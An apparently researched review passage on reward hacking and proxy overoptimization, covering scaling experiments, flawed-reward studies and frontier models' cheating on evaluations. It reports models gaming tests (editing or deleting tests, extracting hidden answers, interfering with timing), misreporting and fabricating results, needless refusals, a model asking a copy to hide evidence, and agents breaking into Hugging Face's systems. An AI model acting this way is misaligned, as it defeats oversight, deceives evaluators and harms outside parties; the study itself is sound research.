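Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When data are plentiful, the limit is σ√(2K), which is proportional to d. This offers a reason why the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d early in the best-of-n curve. Once K exceeds the other term, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify which of the remaining answers are better.

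The highest gold score in each experiment grew roughly in line with √log M. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 percent. The exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M (both explained about 99 percent of the variation), and log M fitted slightly better with noise added to the labels.

The theory explains why the gold score rises and why the gain is limited, but it doesn't explain the fall. A policy that made the best use of limited data would reach the limit and stay there. The fall requires a proxy that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, as in the example with widely spread incorrect answers. More pressure on a fixed proxy therefore reliably brings diminishing returns and often a decline, but when the decline starts depends on errors that the proxy score doesn't reveal.

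### Policy size since 2022

Later experiments have varied the policy's size more widely, with mixed results. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies of up to about 200 billion parameters and confirmed that larger policies gain less from a fixed reward model. They measured performance on mathematics, programming and general knowledge benchmarks, but not the gap between proxy and gold scores. A small gain might therefore mean that the policy was exploiting the reward model or that it had little left to learn from it.

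In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, larger policies overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter policy moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. The smaller policies also relied more on crude features such as length. But these methods have no separate proxy that could be held fixed while the policy grows. The policy serves as its own reward model, so a larger policy is both a stronger optimizer and a better proxy. The result is therefore at least as consistent with the claim that better proxies are harder to exploit as with any claim about capability.

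Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most direct test since Gao and colleagues in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories against a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge. At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO made stories like it more probable. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It was right 79 percent of the time.

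The experiments used two kinds of judge, one that gave its verdict immediately and one that wrote out its reasoning first. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak of the four policies but was also the first to decline, after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when measurement ended at around step 460. This matches the simple projection, which predicts that stronger policies get more out of the proxy at first but run into its flaws sooner.

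The early decline disappeared with the judge that answered immediately. Larger policies got better gold ratings, and the largest peaked near the end, at step 450. Policy size alone therefore doesn't explain the early decline, and something about the reasoning judge must have contributed. The reasoning judge was more accurate than the other judge on pairs of human-written stories, which shows that a proxy's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to how it behaves under optimization pressure.

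Raychev and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they say their curves don't identify a mechanism or prove that a larger policy is harmful in itself. The gold model also gives immediate verdicts, so it may share the biases of the judge that came out ahead. When they asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the policies trained by the immediate judge only 42 times. In one configuration they examined, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy began with the same opening line. Few readers would want that repetition, and the gold ratings didn't reveal it.

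The studies also hold different things equal when they compare policies:

| Experiment | Policy sizes (parameters) | Proxy | Compared at equal | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | Fixed | KL divergence | Smaller gain, same amount of overoptimization |
| Hou and colleagues | 9 to 200 billion | Fixed | Training procedure | Smaller gain, overoptimization not measured |
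| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Grows with the policy | Penalty settings | Less overoptimization |
| Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judge | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed | Training steps | Higher peak, earlier decline |
| Raychev and colleagues, immediate judge | 0.6 to 8 billion | Fixed | Training steps | Higher ratings, no early decline |

The first row and the fourth may not conflict. A policy that moves further from its starting point with each training step will reach the proxy's flaws in fewer steps, even if it reaches them at the same distance. Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved more slowly than the smaller one, but they used a different training algorithm. Raychev and colleagues' surviving records of KL divergence are too heavily processed to settle the question. If a developer trains every model for a fixed number of steps, the decline comes earlier either way,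 but the argument about capability must distinguish between a larger policy being better at finding flaws and only moving faster.

Parameter counts are also a crude measure of capability, and the larger policies in these experiments had few ways to use their extra capability. Every policy could influence its score only by writing an answer for a model to grade. None could inspect the grader, edit a file or take an action that a weaker policy couldn't. The boat reached its lagoon because it could steer there, and the NetHack agent had to survive long enough to eat the mold. If capability leads to exploitation mainly by making new behaviour possible, experiments in which every policy can only write answers would largely miss the effect.

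## Do more capable models exploit a fixed flawed reward more?

A policy that drives a car or sets public-health rules can use extra capability in ways that a policy that only writes answers can't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies of the first kind on deliberately flawed rewards. They held each reward fixed and varied the agent, which comes much closer to intervening on the supposed cause of proxy exploitation than cataloguing failures does.

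### Nine flawed rewards

The agents worked in four simulated settings: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak in a city modelled on Austin, Texas, insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. The researchers wrote nine proxies. Some gave one part of the goal too little weight, some replaced it with a related quantity, and one measured it in only part of the road network. They trained each policy on a proxy alone, then scored it by the true reward. In the main comparison, they increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

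| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No fall |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Abrupt fall |
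| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No fall |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Fall, but not abrupt |

They also varied the agent in three other ways, each in a single setting. Longer training in Riverraid improved both rewards at first, then kept raising the proxy reward while the true reward fell. The proxy there penalized jerky flying too little, apparently the same flaw that did no harm as networks grew, so more training and a larger network don't always have the same effect. In the traffic setting, the researchers let a policy set its acceleration more precisely. In the outbreak setting, they gave a policy better information by testing more of the population. Both changes lowered the true reward, the second only slightly, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward. The simple mechanism, in which agents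 get better at maximizing the proxy, therefore doesn't explain why the true reward fell in these two cases.

Pan and colleagues treat all four changes as increases in "optimization power", which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. That definition merges optimization pressure with capability.

### The car that never merges

The best-known case involves cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The policy controls an automated car on the ramp and sets its acceleration and braking based on the position and speed of that car and its neighbours. The designers want short commutes, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars.

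A small policy merges its car onto the highway, and the cars there slow down a little to make room. A larger policy stops its car on the ramp and leaves it there, so nobody on the highway has to brake. Because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber the ones on the ramp, the average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because the passengers in the stopped car are stuck.

An example with invented numbers shows how average speed can improve while the average commute gets much longer. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. While it waits, the average speed of the ten cars is 22.5 metres per second instead of 20, so the proxy improves. But if it waits for ten minutes and then takes 40 seconds to drive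 the kilometre, the average commute doubles to 100 seconds. The car's commute grows for as long as it waits, but stopping can lower the total speed only by the speed the car would have had.

Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most of the cases where they measured it, even where the agents exploited the proxy. Their most memorable example, the merging case, used an unusually bad proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward.

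### Abrupt shifts

The researchers use the term *phase transition* for a jump like this, where the agent's behavior changes qualitatively past some network size and the true reward drops sharply. Someone who had studied only the smaller merging policies would have seen cars merge, with no sign that a larger policy would stop a car. Fitting a curve to those results would have led them to predict that the earlier pattern would continue.

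Behaviour can change suddenly even when its cause changes gradually. Suppose merging scores 20 for every network, while the best score each can get by keeping the ramp car stopped is 17 for a small network, 19 for a medium one and 21 for a large one. If training settles on whichever behaviour scores higher, the small and medium networks merge and the large one stops its car. The exploit's score rises steadily with network size, but the number of stopped cars stays at zero until the large network. A forecaster could have predicted the change by measuring how well the exploit scored instead of how often it occurred. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, similarly says that capabilities in general can appear suddenly even though the mechanisms behind them develop gradually, so scaling laws fitted to smaller models offer limited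 insight into larger ones.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a policy that people had already checked. Every detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 percent.

The prospects for forecasting have improved in one respect since then. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on programming problems with two known loopholes, and defined the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers used one. They then built a simulator that tracks the probability of a correct answer, an exploit or something else for each problem, without using the network's parameters. It repeatedly samples answers from these probabilities and updates the probabilities by rules learned from real training runs.

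The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict onset for a model with 4 billion. They tested it on eight training set-ups that were new to the simulator. The predictions required some answers from the larger model before its training began, but none from during training. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5 percent, which shows how much the timing varies by chance. The exploitation rate before training did not predict onset well, since a model that started with a higher rate could take much longer to reach onset.

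Researchers tested this forecast, which comes from a model of the process, on runs they had held back, and it worked across a sevenfold increase in size. But it predicts only when a model will adopt a loophole that researchers can already detect, on problems they have already chosen. The merging policies would have been harder to forecast, because nobody had identified stopped cars as a kind of failure before one appeared.

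### When a bigger network did no harm

In four of the nine cases the true reward didn't fall, so a flawed proxy and a larger network don't guarantee harm. One of the Riverraid proxies rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game's ordinary score, which players usually raise by destroying enemies. Larger networks generally flew better. They shot less but survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards went up.

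Some agents in that game exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot. Even so, greater capability mostly improved the agents' flying.

Five of nine also isn't a failure rate, because the researchers wrote the proxies, and some of the falls in true reward depend on how they defined that reward. The larger diabetes policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than the smaller ones did, but used more insulin. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin at the study's prices, and the larger policies didn't prevent enough visits to pay for the extra doses. A patient who cared more about health than money would have preferred them. In the outbreak task, a larger policy imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward only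 because that reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason to.

The networks were also tiny by today's standards. In the merging case, the researchers' trusted reference policy had a single hidden layer of four units.

### Larger language models under the same judge

Comparing exploitation rates across released language models can't show whether size matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that such comparisons don't separate size from training, prompting, architecture or the choice of tasks. A better design is to train several sizes of model from one family on the same flawed reward.

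*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which of a list of criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. That share started at about 39 percent for all three models and rose by about 25 percentage points in each.

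The larger policies still did better by the panel's scores, although all three ended with similar scores from the weak judge. These findings are compatible because exploitation is measured as a share of *new* credits. Suppose a small policy starts out meeting 30 of 100 criteria and a large one 45, and training brings both to 80 by the judge's count. The small policy has gained 50 credits and the large one 35. If 60 percent of the new credits are undeserved in both cases, the small policy ends with 30 undeserved credits and the large one with 21.

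The judge's quality mattered more than the policy's size. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model against a stronger judge, the share of new credits that were undeserved stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions, with no upward trend. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between model sizes could be noise.

### Refusing too often

In Yao, Wang and colleagues' (2026) *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, larger models exploited the reward less. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL image-and-text models to answer harmless requests about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model then labeled responses as exploits if, for example, they were needless refusals or generic answers that ignored the picture. The table gives the percentage of responses labeled as exploits on 320 test requests whose risk was clear.

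| Parameters | Reward for answering or refusing | Reward that also checks a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6 | 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 33.2 | 16.6 |
| 8 billion | 19.1 | 14.5 |
| 32 billion | 18.3 | 11.9 |

Most of the improvement under the simpler reward came before 8 billion parameters. The remaining drop to 18.3 percent amounts to two or three responses.

The simpler reward's point values suggest why size helped. Refusing a dangerous request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3, while answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. Refusing therefore scores higher on average whenever the chance that a request is dangerous exceeds one third, and 36 percent of the training requests were dangerous. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would earn slightly more by refusing everything than by answering everything. If it learned to distinguish them,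 it could earn far more, about 2 points per request, by responding as intended. If larger models are better at recognizing danger, they have less reason to refuse harmless requests.

The same reward had another flaw that extra capability couldn't fix. Any answer to a harmless request earned the same 1.5 points, even if it was unhelpful, and each word subtracted 0.01. So a useful answer of 100 words earned 0.9 points less than a useless one of 10. This may be why the judge rated 54.9 percent of the largest model's responses worse than the model's responses from before reinforcement learning. With the other reward, which gave points for words that also appeared in a reference answer, the figure was 26.4 percent.

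Among responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's, exploits were more common than among responses overall. This was true of both the 32-billion-parameter model and the smallest one, so the remaining exploitation was not simply left over from before.

Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test in which honest skill earned nothing. One exact sentence of refusal earned 5 points, and nearly everything else lost 1. Even a policy that always used the sentence would score below 100 percent on exploitation, because refusing a dangerous request is correct. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with three reinforcement learning algorithms. With DAPO, exploitation fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent as model size increased. With GRPO it stayed between 48 and 53 percent, and with RLOO between 67 and 68 percent. The effect of size can therefore depend on the algorithm even when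 the reward is the same.

### Programming tests with loopholes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. They used an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and the complete set to measure real performance. The proxy had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They counted a solution as an exploit if it passed at least 80 percent of the proxy's tests but less than 10 percent of the complete set. Larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. This suggests that size helps a model notice exploits, although a model can reason about a test without cheating on it.

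A comparison between model sizes can depend heavily on when training stops. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests rose to 49 percent around step 100, then fell to 12 percent while its pass rate on the proxy climbed to 86 percent. Sustained exploitation began only around step 164, and the exploitation rate eventually approached 65 percent. Researchers who stopped at step 100 would have seen the model improving. A smaller model that exploits less by a given step might be unable to find the exploit, or it might only be slower to settle on it.

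Prior training can matter more than size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes training eight models in an environment where they could earn reward by exploiting the check instead of solving the problem. Only two learned to exploit it, the general Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter version specialized for programming. The general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not. After it was fine-tuned on examples that included some exploits, its exploitation rate was near zero at the start of reinforcement learning but rose above 96 percent by the end, one of the highest final rates.

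*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, since its experiments trained models with existing bad habits to behave more consistently and did not hold a flawed reward fixed. Some of these methods reduced reward hacking in 58 percent of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the runs at 70 billion. The paper suggests that larger models may carry out exploits more coherently, which would make the habit more stable.

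### Two effects of size

The table sets out the experiments that trained different agents on the same flawed reward.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Exploitation or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Each of nine proxies | True reward fell in five cases, not in four |
| Pan and colleagues | Training steps, precision of actions, quality of information | One proxy for each comparison | True reward fell in all three |
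| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | 7 to 32 billion parameters | Judge, criteria, training settings | Level, while panel scores improved |
| Yao and colleagues, main experiment | 2 to 32 billion parameters | Each reward, algorithm | Fell |
| Yao and colleagues, stress test | 2 to 8 billion parameters | Reward, each algorithm | Fell under DAPO, roughly level under GRPO and RLOO |
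| Beigi and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Tests and loopholes | Larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests |
| *Countdown-Code* | Eight models | Reward | No clear relation to size |

The results disagree partly because the researchers measured different quantities: a fall in true reward, a share of new credits and a share of all responses. In the rubric experiment, one of these measures stayed level while another improved. But the results also differ too much for measurement alone to explain, since exploitation more than halved as the picture models grew but appeared only in larger networks in the merging case.

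A bigger model is better at finding exploits than a smaller one, but it can also earn more reward honestly. Refusing a request takes no skill, so even the smallest picture model could do it, and extra size mostly helped with the intended task. Small traffic networks could already merge, so extra size added little except the exploit. The programming loopholes require some knowledge of how test software works, but honest solutions were also hard, and even the 14-billion-parameter model's best pass rate on the complete tests was below half. Extra size could therefore make the exploit easier to find before it let honest work earn as much reward. The rubric experiment may lie between these cases, because a model of any size can easily write a vague answer that touches on the right topic. Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes, which overoptimized to the same extent, would fit there too.

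A larger model might also generalize better from the same rewards. According to the analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, better generalization can reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

These explanations came after the results, and an explanation with two opposing effects can fit almost any outcome. This one does predict that if models become able to use an exploit before they can do the task, exploitation should rise with size and then fall. It should be worst in models that can use the exploit but can't yet do the task. None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the exploit and the difficulty of the task separately. Researchers could do so by giving the same programming models easier problems with the same loopholes. If the explanation is right, exploitation should become less common, with the largest drop in models that can now solve most of the problems.

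## Do newer frontier models exploit their tests more?

Most of the evidence about *frontier models*, the most capable ones available at a given time, comes from tests of finished models, because outside researchers can't afford to retrain them on a series of flawed rewards. Comparing releases can show whether exploitation has become more common on a particular test, but it can't easily show why, because many things besides size change between releases.

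### Cheating on METR's tasks

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) increasingly clear cases of models gaming its tasks. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

o3's rate of exploitation varied more than fortyfold between two task sets. METR found exploitation in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. Because the task set can matter this much, testing an old model on one set and a new model on another provides almost no evidence about a trend.

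A year later, METR (2026) tried to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a reliable score, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, though it didn't report the rate.

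METR wanted to know Sol's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. It did this in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
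| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for locating a strong model's 50 percent point. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

This also makes it hard to plot exploitation against capability, because a model's measured capability depends on how much it exploits its tests. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly looks less capable than it is. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. On a graph, Sol would be either an unremarkably capable model that cheats a great deal or, if cheating counts as success, the most capable model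 by a wide margin.

METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Rates in the developers' own reports

AI companies usually release a *system card*, a report on safety tests and capabilities, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included evaluations of reward hacking. When Anthropic announced the two models, it said they were 65 percent less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks particularly prone to them. A few months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported deception on 17 percent of tasks in a coding test, compared with 47 percent for o3. That test measured whether models misreported their work, which often accompanies exploitation but isn't the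 same thing.

The clearest comparison comes from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than Opus 4.6. The test used tasks that had no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the card, gives these rates:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming problems, no added prompt | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
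| Impossible tasks on a computer screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

A big advantage of using impossible tasks to compare releases is that a stronger model can't lower its exploitation rate just by solving more of them honestly. It might still be better at recognising that a task is impossible. The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which is what a test with as few as 40 attempts would give. If the test was that small, the two models would differ by only three attempts without the extra prompt.

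GSO is a benchmark for making software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, a post by its developers, argues that artificial tests like these may address the wrong question. It says that models also find exploits on challenging, realistic problems, and that the developers have seen a growing number of cases. However, that number can grow just because people test more models or look more carefully.

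Anthropic's numbers are harder to track after that. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists no separate test of reward hacking. Instead, the company used an AI model to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training. The review found some cases where Opus 5 edited or deleted tests to pass, and some where it tried to satisfy the criteria it thought a grader would use, but gives no frequency for either. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", in a passage quoted by R&D World.

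The newer model did better in every numerical comparison above, but no single test links these comparisons, so they don't establish a trend across models. For example, we can't work out how Mythos Preview compares with Claude Sonnet 3.7 by combining a 65 percent reduction on tasks prone to shortcuts with a rate on impossible tasks. Companies also decide which tests to publish and which behaviours to train against.

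### A gap that includes honest mistakes

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on two sets of tests for 30 programming tasks, which avoids having to classify individual runs as cheating. The tasks ranged from a program for reading a common data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000. For each task, an agent received a specification and a visible set of tests that checked features one at a time. A hidden set then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The specification required such combinations, and the reference programs passed both sets.

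Their measure of reward hacking is:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between the two, depending on the search method. Stronger models, as measured by the general-knowledge test MMLU, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

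Longer tasks had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The fit had an R² of 0.21, so length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

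Some agents plainly exploited the tests. One "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized test inputs. But an agent can have a large gap without trying to cheat. Suppose all the features of a program work separately, but each pair of features has a 5 percent chance of clashing. A hidden test that combines four features involves six pairs, so the program passes it about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶), and the gap would be about 26 points. A better programmer, whose features clash in only 2 percent of pairs, would have a gap of about 11 points.

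Because visible scores were close to 100 percent, the gap nearly equaled the share of hidden tests that an agent failed. Finding that stronger models have smaller gaps is therefore close to finding that they write better programs. The gap may overstate how much weak models exploit the tests, since they also make more honest mistakes. Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming the proxy. That is reasonable for measuring how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't show how often an agent takes a shortcut instead of doing the work.

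The same caution applies to the effect of length. Larger programs have many more pairs of features that can clash. Longer tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code. Those with over 25,000 lines averaged 54 visible tests, about the same as the shortest group, but had nine times as much code, so there were roughly 840 lines per test instead of 100. The trend may therefore be due to a poorer proxy as much as to a greater tendency to exploit it.

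*EvilGenie* (2025) gives another reason not to treat hidden-test failures as a count of exploits. It compared several methods of detecting reward hacking with human review. An AI judge detected unambiguous cases very well, and hidden tests added very little.

Zhao and colleagues also let the agents revise their programs for longer, which raises optimization pressure without changing the model. The gaps persisted and the worst ones often grew, but the effect of more search wasn't consistent. Keeping whichever version had the best visible score produced the largest gap for OpenAI's Codex, but not for OpenCode, an open-source agent.

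### Harder tasks and the same exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits to make them easier to count. They gave models text games and a simulated file system containing a hidden solution or source code with a deliberate bug. A program recorded whether the model opened the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to infer cheating from a low score.

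They then made three games harder in five steps, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and scrambling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. The same kinds of exploit were available at every step. In most of the games, most of the five models used exploits more often with each increase in difficulty. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough, but the pattern recurred across models.

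This is some evidence that exploitation depends on how difficult honest success is compared with the exploit. The experiments that trained models on a fixed reward had suggested this only after the fact, whereas here the researchers deliberately varied the task's difficulty. But they didn't train the models on these games, so the result concerns habits the models already had, not what they would learn from a flawed reward.

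Task difficulty also complicates comparisons between releases. Suppose a model exploits 5 percent of the tasks that are easy for it and 30 percent of those that are hard. If 60 out of 100 tasks are hard for an older model, it exploits 20 of the 100. If only 20 are hard for a newer model with the same tendencies, it exploits 10, so its greater ability can look like better behaviour. If the evaluators then replace some of the easy tasks until 60 are hard for the newer model, its rate goes back to 20 percent, which can hide the benefit of its greater ability.

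Roth and colleagues also ran twelve models on the same 21 games. The three main OpenAI models, in order of release, had these average rates of exploitation:

| Model | Any planted exploit, average of four types | Hidden solution | Bug in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.0% | 29.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.3% | 23.6% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 0% | 28% |

The average rose and then fell, but the rate for hidden solutions fell throughout. The bug was available in only five games with five runs each, so the drop from 40 to 28 percent is a difference of three runs. A model's rate on one type of exploit was generally a poor predictor of its rate on another. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 read the opponent's secret instructions in 60 percent of runs where it could, but opened the hidden solution in only 10 percent.

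Exploitation had little relation to skill. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the average rate of exploitation and the share of games won without exploits was about 0.3. It dropped to about 0.1 without Google's Gemma 4, which was by far the weakest player. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the win share leaves out the games in which a model cheated, and those may have been the ones it found hardest.

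An earlier informal comparison found no steady trend either. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, o3 exploited four test scenarios far more than any other model, including the older o1-preview. But among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited them more than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the later Opus 4. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the models tested.

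### What else changes between releases

The rate fell from 45 percent for Opus 4.6 to 37.5 percent for Mythos Preview. Greater capability alone might have lowered it by 7.5 points, or greater capability might have raised it by 10 points while better training lowered it by 17.5. Both explanations fit the published numbers exactly. More comparisons like this won't show which is right unless they include models that differ in capability or training but not both.

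*EvalSafetyGap* audits ten leading models using public evidence, but presents all the results as descriptive and as a source of hypotheses. It treats the cases METR reported in 2025 as examples tied to particular tasks and software, not as estimates of how common exploitation is. It does not compare numbers from different papers when their methods differ enough to change what the numbers measure. It also cautions that when exploitation looks like one form of Goodhart's law, the resemblance is not enough to show that the corresponding mechanism caused the exploitation.

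Comparing models that share a starting point is more informative. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on multi-step tasks with tools, where they could take shortcuts such as skipping a required check or tampering with the code that evaluated them. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate was 0.6 percent and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was 13.9 percent. DeepSeek built both from the same pretrained network, so differences in size or initial training text can't explain the gap.

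The most likely explanation is how DeepSeek trained the two models after pretraining. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It avoided using a learned reward model because it was worried about reward hacking. DeepSeek also gave V3 some reinforcement learning, but first fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, a step it skipped for R1-Zero. R1-Zero may therefore exploit its tests more because of the rewards it received, because it lacked the training that made V3 a well-behaved assistant, or both. R1-Zero is also much better at mathematics than V3, so the comparison doesn't hold capability fixed.

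A model's behaviour can change a lot even during its development. Anthropic reports that nearly all the significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, and that it adjusted the training several times with these behaviours in mind. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes settings. A new release's behaviour therefore depends partly on which problems its developer noticed beforehand.

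Evaluators may also become worse at detecting exploitation, so the reported rate can fall while the true rate rises. Suppose an older model exploits 20 percent of its tasks and evaluators catch 90 percent of those cases, so they report a rate of 18 percent. If its successor exploits 25 percent but hides it better, and evaluators catch only 60 percent of those cases, they will report 15 percent. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it. OpenAI had told METR about the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

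Comparisons between releases can still rule out the simplest forecast, that every more capable model will exploit its tests more often than the last. Mythos Preview didn't on the impossible tasks, and GPT-5.4 didn't in the text games. These results are compatible with the weaker claim that greater capability raises the rate unless something else lowers it. Sol's record on METR's tasks is also compatible with that claim, but it adds little support because Sol differs from other companies' models in so many ways.

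### Fewer incidents, larger consequences

A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet by almost every measure, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. People also give it more access and harder work, and supervise it less closely because it is usually reliable. Anthropic's routine tests hadn't revealed how serious the early versions' behaviour could be, because long sessions on networked computers were hard to imitate in those tests.

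In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

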